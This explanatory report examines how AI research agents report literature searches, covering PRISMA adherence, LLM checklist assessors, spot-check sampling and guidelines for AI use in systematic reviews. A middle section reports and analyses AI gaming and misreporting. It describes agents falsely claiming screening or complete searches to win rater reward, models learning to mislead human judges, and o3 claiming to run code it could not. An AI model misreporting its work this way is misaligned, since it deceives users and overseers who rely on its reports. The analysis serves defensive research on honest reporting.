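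The researchers assessed the first revised version of each manuscript. A search counted as adequately reported only if it satisfied all four PRISMA-S items they had chosen in advance. They used ROBIS's questions about the search to assess risk of bias. Two assessors judged each manuscript without knowing its group.

| | Librarian invited | Usual peer review | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
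|---|---|---|---|
| Revised manuscripts assessed | 76 | 90 | – |
| Adequately reported searches | – | – | 4.4 points (−2.0 to 10.7) |
| Risk of bias in searches | – | – | 0.5 points (−13.7 to 14.6) |
| Manuscripts rejected after peer review | 98 | 70 | 13.8 points (3.9 to 23.8) |

Inviting a librarian to review manuscripts made no clear difference to either main outcome, quality of reporting or risk of bias. The trial's results suggest that a large improvement in reporting is unlikely, but the estimate for risk of bias is too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. Editors rejected about half of the manuscripts that a librarian had been invited to review, compared with about a third of the others.

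The rejections complicate the comparison because the researchers could assess only manuscripts that authors had revised and resubmitted, so the two groups were no longer strictly random. If the librarians had mainly caused editors to reject papers with bad searches, we would expect the remaining papers to have noticeably better searches, but the trial did not find this. Perhaps the editors rejected those papers for other reasons that the librarians had raised. *Perspectives of Librarians and Information Specialists on Conducting Methodological Peer Reviews*, which surveyed the librarians afterwards, reports that besides searches they commented on research questions, results, conclusions and even plagiarism.

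In that survey, 67% of the librarians believed they had influenced the editors' decisions, and 59% believed they had influenced the authors' revisions. The trial supports the first belief better than the second. Authors who have finished a review are reluctant to run a new search because they would have to screen again and perhaps redo the analysis. An agent could run a corrected search in minutes, so an expert's comments might have more effect on an AI's review than they had on these authors' reviews.

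The trial is less encouraging about raters without such training. Nearly all the librarians who answered the survey had at least six years in the profession, and most had long advised researchers on systematic reviews. If their involvement barely changed the reported searches, a lay rater's comments would probably change them less. But a rater who scores a finished answer does a job closer to an editor's than an author's, and the librarians did seem to affect editors' decisions. The trial doesn't show whether the additional rejections were correct.

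No published study seems to have tested whether lay raters can audit an AI's report of its search and exclusions. The closest studies used doctoral students in their own fields or volunteers with experience of systematic reviews. Someone without training could probably check that a list of exclusions exists and has the stated number of entries. Noticing that a query lacks an important synonym is much harder, as the faulty migraine search showed.

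### Models as checklist assessors

Language models can apply a checklist far more quickly than human reviewers. In *Can AI assess literature like experts?*, Zhou and Hu (2025) timed two models at about 33 seconds per article, compared with 26 minutes for humans. The tests below compare several models' answers with those of human appraisers. They come from Kataoka, So and colleagues, *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025); Forero, Abreu and colleagues, *Large Language Models and the Analyses of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines* (2025) and *Automated analyses of risk of bias and critical appraisal of systematic reviews* (2025); Yao and colleagues; and Marques-Cruz, Pinto and colleagues, *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment of the methodological quality* (2025).

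| Study | Checklist | Reviews | Agreement with human appraisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kataoka and colleagues | PRISMA 2020 | 10 | 69% to 83%, depending on the model |
| Forero and colleagues | PRISMA 2020 | 20 | 61% to 70%, depending on the model |
| Forero and colleagues | ROBIS | 20 | 58% for the best model |
| Forero and colleagues | AMSTAR 2 | 20 | 70% for the best model |
| Yao and colleagues | AMSTAR 2 | 114 | 75%, and over 90% on critical items with step-by-step instructions |
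| Marques-Cruz and colleagues | ReMarQ | 100 | 96.5% for the best model |

ReMarQ consists of 27 yes-or-no items. The best-performing model was GPT-3.5, an old model that Marques-Cruz and colleagues had trained further on 300 reviews that people had already assessed. Narrow questions and relevant training therefore seem to matter more than general ability. Zhou and Hu found a similar pattern across four appraisal tools, with models matching human ratings best on a simple scale for trials and worst on AMSTAR 2.

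Most of the other models were fairly lenient. In the PRISMA study by Forero and colleagues, human experts found that reviews satisfied 61% of the checklist on average, while the four models' averages were between 84% and 91%. Kataoka and colleagues tested one model, Qwen3-Max, on 120 rehabilitation reviews. It correctly classified 95.1% of the items that the reviews had reported but only 49.3% of those they had not. For 14 items, it marked the information as present in every review that lacked it. Its overall accuracy was 78.2%, but the published rates imply that the reviews had reported about 63% of all items, so an assessor who ticked every box would have scored about 63%.

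The results for searches and exclusions are worse than the averages suggest. Qwen3-Max correctly judged whether a review gave its full search strategy in 68 of the 120 reviews (57%). It credited 40 reviews with naming their excluded studies and explaining the exclusions, but the human assessors agreed on only 17 of them. Yao and colleagues' model did little better on the same point under AMSTAR 2, even with step-by-step instructions. Their figures imply that it approved the excluded-studies list in 14 reviews and that people agreed on six of those, so a rater who relied on its approval would have been wrong more often than right. Its agreement rate on that item was still 93%, because hardly any of the reviews had a satisfactory list and the model correctly rejected most of the rest.

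Part of the difficulty is that reviewers often put such lists in figures and supplementary files, where Yao and colleagues' model struggled to find information. Giving the rater's software one complete file for an AI synthesis could avoid this problem. The choice of model also matters. In Kataoka and colleagues' comparison of ten models, GPT-5 correctly identified 85.7% of missing items, while GPT-4o identified 33.9%. GPT-5 also more often marked present items as missing, but checking a false alarm takes a person only a minute or two. Across the ten models, accuracy averaged about 79% with the checklist in the prompt and 45% without it.

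These tests are at least a year old, and the models of late 2026 may be considerably more accurate. But each model worked from the review's own text, so even a perfect one would have accepted a well-written description of work that nobody did. To find out whether an exclusion was right, a rater has to look at the excluded record itself.

### Spot checks

Nobody has to look at every record. Suppose a share *f* of an agent's exclusions are wrong and a rater checks *k* of them at random. Each has a probability of 1 − *f* of being right, so the chance that all of them are right is (1 − *f*)ᵏ, and the chance of finding at least one mistake is

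1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If 5% of the exclusions are wrong, a rater who checks 59 of them at random has a just over 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of finding at least one wrong exclusion. At one minute per abstract, this takes about an hour, roughly as long as one AMSTAR 2 assessment.

| Share of exclusions that are wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
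| 1% | 299 |

If all 59 exclusions are right, the rater can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of all the exclusions are wrong. That may not be reassuring, because the agent in the invented synthesis rejected 1,000 records on title and abstract, and 5% of those would be 50 papers, about four times the 12 trials it included. A more realistic failure would be missing two of 14 relevant trials, which is close to the miss rate of a single volunteer screener. Then only 0.2% of the exclusions would be wrong. A random sample of 59 would have about an 11% chance of including at least one of the two missed trials, and the rater would have to read 777 of the 1,000 records to raise that chance to 95%.

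The rater can do better by looking where mistakes are likely. With time for 59 checks, they could read all 14 papers that the agent rejected after full reading, then the 25 rejected abstracts that it had scored highest, and choose the last 20 at random. The random checks are still necessary because the agent may misinterpret a term and give a relevant trial a very low score. Only the random checks let the rater directly estimate the error rate for the whole list.

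The formula assumes that raters recognise every wrong exclusion they check. If they notice only half of them, the effective share falls from 5% to 2.5%, and they need 119 checks. The agent could help lay raters by quoting the words in each abstract that fail a criterion, so that they can compare the quotation with the criterion instead of making a difficult judgement.

Sampling also depends on a complete list. Suppose 50 of 1,000 exclusions are wrong, but 40 of those 50 are missing from the rater's list. The list then has 960 entries with ten mistakes, and the chance that 59 checks find at least one mistake drops from 95% to about 46%. This can happen without deceit if an agent drops records before they are logged, as in PARIS's second run. The list should therefore come from the retrieval log, and the software should lock it before sampling begins. The rater should draw the sample, because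 the agent could choose its safest exclusions.

Each entry must also be truthful. If an entry gives only a paraphrase, such as "a study of bedding and allergens", a rater would have no reason to suspect that the paper was a randomised trial of mattress covers in asthma. The rater needs the title and abstract as the database supplied them. Spot checks still cover only what the search returned, so somebody has to examine the agent's queries or search again to find out whether they missed a trial.

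## What happens when a well-made report earns a reward?

Many journals tell review authors to follow PRISMA, and publishing a systematic review helps their careers, so they have a reason to look thorough as well as be thorough. Training an AI on raters' scores could give it the same reason, so experience with human authors is a useful guide to what might happen.

### Endorsing and citing PRISMA

In *Evaluations of the uptake and impact of the Preferred Reporting Items*, Page and Moher (2017) pooled 57 studies that had checked a total of 6,487 reviews against the 2009 version of PRISMA. Even among the 2,382 reviews known to be from 2010 or later, nine of the 27 items were missing or incomplete in more than a third. Only 21% satisfied the item on protocols and registration.

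Page and Moher also found eight studies of whether journals that endorse PRISMA publish better-reported reviews. Six covered journals that only recommended PRISMA, and two covered journals that asked for a completed checklist. None was a prospective controlled study. Page and Moher, who both helped develop PRISMA, point out that a drug would have to meet a higher standard of evidence. Endorsement was also often weak. *From QUOROM to PRISMA* surveyed the instructions of 146 leading medical journals in 2011 and found only 12 that encouraged or required authors to submit the checklist or state that they had followed it.

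Reporting has improved in some fields. According to *Quality of systematic reviews and meta‐analyses in dermatology*, reviews from 2019 reported 3.6 more PRISMA items on average than reviews from 2010, and by 2019 seven of the ten journals studied required or recommended PRISMA. But the improvement may have causes other than journal policy, such as better training or more room for online supplements.

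Of 119 non-Cochrane reviews of treatments from February 2014, 42 mentioned PRISMA, and these reported nearly all of the 26 items checked more often than the other 77 did. That could be because PRISMA helped, or because careful authors were more likely to mention it.

By 2020, the advantage of citing a reporting guideline was hard to find. Nguyen, Kanukula and colleagues (2022), in *Changing patterns in reporting and sharing of review data in systematic reviews*, examined 300 reviews from November 2020. Of these, 245 (82%) cited a guideline, compared with 29% of a 2014 sample. The reviews that cited one were not clearly better reported on any of the 27 items compared. Only 55 reviews cited no guideline, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the change would make sense if citing a guideline was a sign of care only while few authors did it.

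Studies of PRISMA 2020 give similar results. *Enhancing Reporting Quality Using the Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Review* compared emergency medicine reviews that used PRISMA 2020 with reviews that did not (31 and 100 respectively, as implied by the published totals). The reviews that used it did significantly better on one of 41 items, the assessment of reporting bias. At the usual threshold, we would expect about two significant differences by chance.

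Ivaldi, Burgos and colleagues (2024), in *Adherence to PRISMA 2020 statement assessed through the expanded checklist*, checked 67 non-Cochrane reviews that claimed to use PRISMA 2020. None satisfied every item, and on average they satisfied 43% of the items. Only seven properly reported their excluded studies, and only eight properly reported their search strategy. The test was strict, because a review failed an item if it left out any essential element, and sometimes even if the item did not apply.

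Such percentages depend heavily on the scoring rules. In *Methods and results of studies on reporting guideline adherence are poorly reported*, Dal Santo, Rice and colleagues examined 148 studies that rated published research against a reporting guideline. Of the 59 that used PRISMA or one of its extensions, only one explained its ratings fully enough for someone else to repeat them. The comparisons between users and non-users are more informative than the raw percentages because each study applied the same rules to both groups.

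Many authors also misunderstand what they are claiming. *PRISMA 2020 Is a Reporting Guideline for Systematic Reviews* (Østengaard, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a sample of 200 reviews citing PRISMA 2020, 55.5% described using it for something other than reporting, typically as a guide to doing the review. Some of this may be loose wording. But an author who thinks PRISMA explains how to search will find no advice in it on which databases to choose.

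### Requests that change a manuscript

Several randomised trials, which can separate cause from association, have tested ways of getting authors to report more. They cover various kinds of medical research, and the most successful one was about reports of clinical trials, which have a guideline called CONSORT.

In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) randomised 24 manuscripts at BMJ Open whose authors had all submitted a CONSORT checklist. For half of the manuscripts, a researcher who knew the guideline well compared the checklist with the text on eight important items and wrote specific requests for whatever was missing. The authors received these requests with the usual peer reviews.

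After revision, the manuscripts that received the extra check adequately reported an average of 7.0 of the eight items, compared with 5.7 for the others. The adjusted difference was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). Blanco and colleagues had to estimate scores for six manuscripts that were rejected before revision. One person at one journal did all the checking, which took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript.

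Simpler measures have had less effect. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* describes two randomised trials with 421 manuscripts in which journals asked peer reviewers to check particular items, but reporting did not improve. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, gave some authors a template with the guideline's items built in. Those authors completely reported 57% of the items, compared with 50% for authors who received only a recommendation and general advice. However, only 37 of 130 participants returned a manuscript, and the interval for the difference runs from −4.6 to 18.4 percentage points.

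In the BMJ Open trial, authors had completed a reporting checklist, and their reporting improved when someone compared the checklist with the text and asked for specific changes before the editor's next decision. Nguyen and colleagues found something similar with data sharing, which an editor can check by looking for a file. Authors shared data or other materials in 18% of reviews in journals that required either sharing or an availability statement, compared with 2% in other journals. That comparison was not randomised, and 18% is still low.

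### Reviews made to a formula

A review can be fully reported and still have little reason to exist. John Ioannidis, a researcher who studies the reliability of science, argued this in his 2016 paper *The Mass Production of Redundant, Misleading, and Conflicted Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses*. In an interview for KQED's *reviews of medical studies may be tainted by funders influence*, he cited 185 meta-analyses of antidepressants for major depression, all published within seven years. About 80% had industry funding or other conflicts of interest. A second review of the same trials can be a useful check on the first, but 25 a year are hard to justify. The PRISMA checklist includes a reason for doing the review, and any of the 185 teams could have written a plausible one.

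Systematic reviews also suit paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers who need publications. As *The role of reviewers in the era of systematic reviews and meta-analysis* explains, a mill can produce a review on demand because it doesn't have to collect new data.

Language models make this kind of work easier. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) looked for papers that tested the same link between two variables in the same American health survey. They found 411, of which 12 were from 2022 and 198 from 2024, while the total number of papers using the survey only doubled. They then had language models rewrite published papers into three "new" ones. Each took about two hours, and none exceeded a leading plagiarism checker's usual warning threshold for matching a single source.

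The 411 papers were primary studies, and Maupin and colleagues did not show that AI wrote them. They warn that the same could happen with systematic reviews, and reviews may be easier to imitate because PRISMA lists what a good one contains.

There is less evidence on AI-assisted reviews. Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues (2026), in *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews*, examined 188 reviews whose authors had declared their use of AI or other automation. In 154 of these, the authors said they followed a reporting checklist, but only 93 supported this with the right checklist and a proper, current citation. Only two reviews disclosed their prompts.

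It would be wrong to attribute these faults to AI, because there was no comparison group and in 92% of the reviews the authors said they had used the tools only for writing. Fifty-eight percent of the reviews had no registered protocol, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the same share of reviews from 2020, before ChatGPT, cited neither a protocol nor a registration. The sample would also miss reviews whose authors hid their use of AI. A more direct study will assess the methods of finished AI-assisted reviews, but only its protocol, *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews*, had been published by May 2026.

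### How a score becomes a habit

An AI in training receives its reward more directly than an author does. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model answers the same question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. If the rater can't distinguish real work from a description of it, the model can earn the same reward for describing the work as for doing it.

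Suppose an agent writes four reports on mattress covers and asthma, and the rater scores them only on screening. The table shows three possible rules. The first follows PRISMA and gives a point for disclosing the number of screeners. The second follows AMSTAR 2 and gives a point for using two screeners, relying on the report for the number. The third is the same as the second, but the rater also checks the report against the log and deducts a point for a false claim.

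| What the agent did and wrote | Disclosure | Two screeners, as reported | Two screeners, checked against the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened twice and said so | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Screened once and said so | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Screened once and claimed to have screened twice | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Screened once and did not mention it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |

Under the second rule, the honest report of double screening and the false one both score half a point above average, so training encourages them equally. The false report takes only one extra sentence, while the honest one requires screening perhaps 1,000 records a second time. If the training also penalises runs that take long or use a lot of compute, lying becomes the better strategy. The agent that admitted to screening once scores half a point below average, so training discourages its honesty.

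A pure disclosure rule avoids that penalty, but it gives the agent no reason to screen twice and rewards the false report as much as the honest ones. Only the third rule rewards the honest report of double screening more than any other report.

### Experiments with rewarded models

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to win human approval when answering questions about long passages and writing programs. People then judged the results in three to ten minutes. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. The trained models defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, which is close to what happens in a slanted literature review. The models were small and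 the judges had little time, but people who rate research reports are often short of time too.

A model may also learn to distinguish what its grader wants from what its user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another, then observed which it chose. Later versions chose the grader's preference more often. If such a model believed that its grader counted exclusions and its user wanted the right trials, more training could push it to favour the count over the right trials.

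Adding citations may be an easy way to make an answer look thorough. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared pairs of answers from AI systems with web search. People tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. Longer or better answers may also contain more citations, so the votes do not prove that the citations caused the preference. A developer who trained a model on such votes would still risk teaching it to add links.

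The best-known case of a model falsely reporting its work is OpenAI's o3. In 2025 the research organisation Transluce found that a pre-release version claimed to have run code on a laptop, although it had no tool for doing so. OpenAI later explained in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) that reasoning models can learn to lie about finishing a task, or to be overconfident, because doing so earns a high reward in training. As a test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about images. o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

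OpenAI had trained GPT-5 partly on tasks that were partially or wholly impossible, some with browsing tools that were switched off or returned errors, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish. The large drop suggests that this helped, although the two models differed in many other ways. Several later models, including versions of GPT-5.6, still overclaimed frequently in OverclaimBench.

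### Does honesty about gaps cost points?

Ordinary marking schemes can discourage honesty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Falsely claiming a complete search is a similar gamble, and its expected value depends on how often the rater catches it.

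Suppose a report that claims a complete search scores 1 if nobody finds it false, and −*c* if somebody does. An honest report of the same incomplete search scores *h*, and the rater catches a false claim with probability *q*. Lying then earns (1 − *q*) − *qc* on average, so honesty scores higher only if

*q* > (1 − *h*) / (1 + *c*)

If the honest report scores 0.7 and a caught lie scores 0, the rater has to catch more than 30% of false claims for honesty to score higher on average. If a caught lie scores −2, catching just over 10% is enough. A rater who reads only the report catches almost none, so honesty scores higher only if admitting a gap loses no points.

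Developers can easily measure *h* for their own raters. They can make two versions of the report of an incomplete search on mattress covers, identical except that one includes "I did not open 60 of the 75 results" and the other includes "I reviewed all 75 results". Each rater should see only one version. If the second version gets a higher score, the scoring system rewards the false claim.

### Comparing the remedies

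For statements of fact, the most promising remedy is to score the methods report against the retrieval log. Software can check every query, date and count, so *q* approaches 1 for those statements with almost no effort. The score should depend on whether the report and the log agree. If it also rose with the number of pages in the log, an agent could earn points by opening pages it would not use.

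Random deep checks can cover questions that can't be settled from the log, such as whether an exclusion was right, and they need not cover every report. Under the formula, with a score of −2 for a caught lie and the earlier honest score of 0.7, a developer could check 20% of reports and still favour honesty if the checker recognised a false statement more than half the time. But large penalties make the checker's mistakes more harmful. An agent that loses points for an ambiguous phrase may learn to write vaguely, and one that loses points for any disputed exclusion may learn to include everything.

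Rewarding an agent for admitting gaps reduces its incentive to lie about them, but it also lets the agent earn points with generic caveats. "This search may have missed relevant studies" is true of every search, so it gives the reader no useful information. The agent should earn points only for disclosing specific gaps that can be confirmed in the log, such as six trials for which it saw only the abstracts. An honest account of an incomplete search should also score below an honest account of a complete one, or the agent will have no reason to finish the search.

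One way to balance these aims is to score the confession separately. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI had a model write an answer and then a report on whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, and nothing in it could change the score for the answer. The model often admitted faults it had hidden in its answer, and training modestly improved its honesty. A methods report could work the same way, with one score for the synthesis and another for whether the report describes the search truthfully. This protects an agent that admits a shortcut, but a rater who can't see the shortcut may still reward the resulting synthesis.

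Developers already train research agents with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model uses to score a report. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes one such agent, whose rubrics change during training to reflect what it has recently found and written. Some criteria penalise tricks that have started to earn points. A fixed PRISMA-like checklist would lack this defence, and the agent could practise against the same 27 items thousands of times.

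Even a changing rubric needs a check from outside the training process. Developers could set aside questions with known answers, such as those from existing systematic reviews, and never use them for reward. If the agent's methods reports keep scoring higher while it finds no more of the known trials, it has learned to write better reports without searching better.

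## How much of the standard suits an ordinary AI answer?

Several sets of rules now cover how to report the use of AI in a formal systematic review. Someone who asks an AI assistant whether to buy a mattress cover wants an answer in a minute or two, and may not want an account of the search. The rules for formal reviews are still a sensible place to start, because writing them meant deciding which uses of AI a reader needs to know about.

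### The joint position statement and RAISE

In 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (known for reviews of social policy), JBI (which specialises in health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence agreed on a common policy for using AI in their systematic reviews. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis Across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. They remain responsible for the whole review, and people must oversee the AI.

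Authors should declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements, including when it decides whether a study qualifies, extracts results, rates risk of bias or drafts text about the strength of the evidence. They generally don't have to mention AI that only improved their spelling, grammar or structure. For each declared tool, they give its name, version and date of use, the steps it affected, evidence that it suits the review, any interest they have in it, and its limitations.

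For a deep research agent, this rule would cover nearly everything. The agent chooses the sources, extracts the results and words the conclusion, so exempting grammar checks would hardly shorten its report. Another part of the policy is more useful for ordinary answers. Flemyng and colleagues tell authors to consider who will use the review, for what purpose, and how much error they could tolerate. For example, if a team in a hurry has only one person to screen abstracts, adding an AI as a second screener could reduce the number of missed studies.

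The policy builds on RAISE (Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations by more than 30 authors. According to Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, an online survey drew 164 responses, and the team posted a first paper in September 2024. In summer 2025 they expanded it to three papers, which they have since updated twice. The first sets out who is responsible for what, the second explains how to build and evaluate tools, and the third explains how to choose and use them. Cochrane (2026) describes the collection as "living", so it will probably keep changing.

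The third paper includes a framework for deciding whether to hand a task to a tool. Reviewers ask what the tool is for, where its training and test data came from, whether it performs well enough in validation, whether they have the skills to use it, and how open its documentation is. They then use the tool, use it with extra safeguards, or reject it. The framework cannot rely on an agreed minimum accuracy because, as Thomas and Hair acknowledge, the field doesn't have one.

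Thomas and Hair also distinguish validation from verification. If AI screens studies, extracts data or assesses quality, reviewers should validate it by testing its performance within their own review. If it drafts text or translates a search query, they can verify the output directly. A person who asks an AI about mattress covers could verify a few sentences against their sources, but would almost never test the AI on a set of trials with known answers.

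RAISE assigns separate duties to reviewers, methodologists, organisations and tool developers. An ordinary AI answer has a developer and a user, but no reviewer who has accepted responsibility for it. The developer would therefore have to take on most of the duties that a user cannot reasonably carry out.

### The dispute over PRISMA-trAIce

Holst (2025), in *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews*, proposed a checklist called PRISMA-trAIce for reviews in any field that use AI as a tool. Authors report their full prompts and model settings, the share of the AI's outputs that people checked, and how they resolved disagreements between people and the AI. An adapted flow diagram counts the AI's exclusions separately from human ones. (The article gives the number of items as 14, but its table lists 17.)

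The checklist's items come from existing guidelines on other uses of AI, such as trials of AI in medicine. Holst did not survey experts or hold a consensus meeting, and argues that a process lasting several years could produce a guideline that is out of date when it is published. The checklist is presented as a proposal, and annual revisions are planned. It has not yet been formally tested for how well it works for users.

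In August 2026, five members of the PRISMA Executive, which oversees PRISMA and its extensions, publicly refused to endorse the PRISMA-trAIce checklist. Moher, Page and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRISMA-trAIce*, a letter to the journal, that the checklist's developers had not followed the Executive's process and had given very little information on how they selected the items. The five members argue that users take the PRISMA name to mean that a checklist has gone through a rigorous consensus process, and that an unofficial extension could confuse authors.

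The objection to the name is fair, especially since many authors already misunderstand what PRISMA is for, but it gives little reason to think the items themselves are wrong. Holst's worry about delay is also reasonable, because PRISMA 2020 took more than two years from its survey to publication. However, items such as the tool's name, the prompt and the amount of human checking would probably stay relevant for several generations of models. Both sides agree that PRISMA needs guidance on AI. Moher and colleagues promise an official version soon, and according to Cochrane, work on a partial update of PRISMA 2020 was under way in September 2026.

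### PRISMA-LLM

In *PRISMA-LLM*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) analysed 888 papers on automating systematic reviews, with data up to mid-2025. Among papers published since 2023, 38.0% of those on software products reported no evaluation, compared with 9.3% of those on large language models (LLMs). They also scored each paper from 0 to 15 on how much it reported about performance, comparisons, modifications, resources and limitations. The table groups the papers more finely, and its first row covers those that used only a software product.

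| Type of automation | Average score | Papers with no evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Software product only | 2.6 | 44.4% |
| Prompts to an LLM | 5.2 | 13.4% |
| LLM with a structured workflow | 8.4 | 1.7% |
| LLM with retrieval, adaptation or agents | 9.1 | 0% |

These figures describe what the papers reported, so they do not show which systems worked best. Zabaleta and Lin point out that researchers who build an elaborate workflow often write a paper to present and test it, while those who use a ready-made product may be writing about something else. The pattern is still a concern for ordinary users, who nearly always rely on a ready-made product.

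A system can get a good evaluation and still be unable to work alone. Of 118 LLM papers with wholly positive evaluations, 52% reported that the system fell short of the reliability or performance its task required. For example, a tool might save a reviewer many hours of screening but miss too many trials to be used without supervision.

PRISMA-LLM has five levels of disclosure. At level 1, for off-the-shelf software, authors report details such as the product, its version and its settings. Level 2 adds the model and prompts, and level 3 adds any examples, scoring rubrics or voting between models. Level 4, for single agents and systems that retrieve documents, adds the sources searched, the agent's actions and how it handled failures. Level 5, for systems with several agents, adds each agent's role and how the agents hand off work and resolve conflicts.

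The levels measure complexity, which Zabaleta and Lin deliberately keep separate from risk. A single prompt that rejects trials without a human check could do more harm than five agents that only polish the text. Zabaleta and Lin therefore expect stronger evaluation at any level if the AI can change a review's included studies or conclusions. They expect the same if people check little of the AI's work, if the system is proprietary or may change, or if its errors would be hard to trace or reverse.

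The disclosure levels would produce odd results for everyday questions. If a product divides a question about mattress covers among several subagents, it is at level 5, even if the user only wants to know whether a cover is worth $30. But much of the level 5 detail, such as the agents' roles and instructions, would be the same for thousands of answers. The developer could publish it once for each version of the product, along with evidence of how well that version works.

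### The cost of a review and the CESAR study

Earlier estimates put a human systematic review at 67 weeks and about US$141,000. The median cost for LUMEN, an AI system, is US$22.65. That would hardly pay for an hour of a specialist's time, so it can't include much human checking. Cao reports that otto-SR reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, which would traditionally take about 12 work-years. Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* (2026) describes a more modest estimate from an Oxford and Imperial College London paper that AI could make literature reviews nearly 20 times faster, with people still overseeing the work.

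According to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, which summarises research on AI search tools, time spent writing prompts, screening and checking results can offset the savings, and faster searches may also find fewer of the relevant studies. Human reviewers make mistakes too. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites evidence that about 15% of the data items people extract contain errors, most of them minor.

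How much reporting is reasonable depends partly on the time and money it takes. A methods section adds little work to a review that takes more than a year. But applying AMSTAR 2 to a single AI synthesis could take a person 51 minutes, and that person's time would probably cost more than the synthesis.

Cochrane's CESAR study should provide better evidence on whether AI can reliably screen titles and abstracts, screen full texts and extract data. It compares AI tools with the usual method, in which two people work independently. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes a design modelled on adaptive platform trials, in which researchers test several drugs against one control group and add or drop drugs as results come in.

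In Cochrane's platform study, teams will use the tools to update real Cochrane reviews. Cochrane says there will be about 15 updates, while slides hosted by the National Academies give 10 to 15, chosen for convenience. The researchers will allocate the tools by block randomisation and compare partly and fully automated work with the conventional method. Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane selects Laser AI and Nested Knowledge for evidence synthesis platform study* reports that Cochrane chose these first two tools from 48 submissions, and that it does not endorse a tool by including it.

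The researchers will measure accuracy, time, ease of use and how consistent a tool's results are when it repeats a task. They will also examine whether its errors change a review's findings or conclusions, which Cochrane says nobody has yet quantified for AI. Cochrane aimed to have results in the latter part of 2026, but none seem to have appeared by early December.

Fifteen reviews may be too few to establish whether a tool's errors change reviews' conclusions. If the errors would change the conclusions of one review in ten, the chance of seeing no changed conclusion in 15 reviews is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. With ten reviews it is about 35%. Finding no changed conclusions would therefore not rule out an error rate that matters for clinical guidelines, although that rate might be acceptable for a question about bedding.

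### Rapid reviews and scoping reviews

When someone needs an answer soon, human reviewers can do a rapid review, which uses simpler methods than a full systematic review. Affengruber, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid review methods series*, strongly encourage using software in rapid reviews, but expect the methods to remain systematic, transparent and reproducible. The same Cochrane group later published a statement on AI, *Responsible integration of artificial intelligence in rapid reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, 2025).

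A team might search only one database for trials of mattress covers and have one person screen the results. If the team discloses both shortcuts, a doctor can decide whether the review is good enough for the purpose. An AI could likewise name the steps it skipped. A short statement such as "I did not search a medical database" would give the user information that a list of citations doesn't.

Scoping reviews map what research exists on a subject and often do not judge how trustworthy it is. PRISMA's 2018 extension for scoping reviews has 20 essential items and two optional ones. The optional items cover critical appraisal of individual sources and apply only if the review included such an appraisal.

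This precedent allows a shorter report, but it also limits the conclusions the report can support. A scoping review could report that eight trials have tested mattress covers in adults with asthma. Without appraising the trials, its authors would have little basis for recommending the covers. Likewise, an AI agent that hasn't assessed the trials can describe what they reported, but it shouldn't tell the user that covers work.

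### What products disclose

Deep research products already disclose part of their work. General products mainly show the pages they cite and sometimes a research plan. Consensus and Elicit, which sell to researchers, also provide flow diagrams.

The more specialised products therefore seem to disclose more, which makes sense if their customers have to write methods sections. Even these customers may find the figures unclear. The AI Search Evidence Wiki reports that Elicit users like its speed and ease of use but worry about the transparency of its result counts. An ordinary user cannot learn from any of the disclosures above how often the product misses important evidence.

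### Disclosure in proportion to the stakes

The advice to consider how much error users can tolerate suggests that an agent should disclose more when the stakes are higher. An agent that helps write a treatment guideline should explain its exclusions, while one that recommends bedding probably need not. But an agent often can't tell how high the stakes are. A question about mattress covers could come from a curious shopper, the parent of a child with severe asthma, or somebody drafting advice for a hospital.

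The stakes can also change later. A user might ask out of curiosity and then forward the answer to a doctor. If the software kept a log, the doctor can still find out how the agent searched. That is a good reason to record every search in full, even if most users see only a one-sentence summary.

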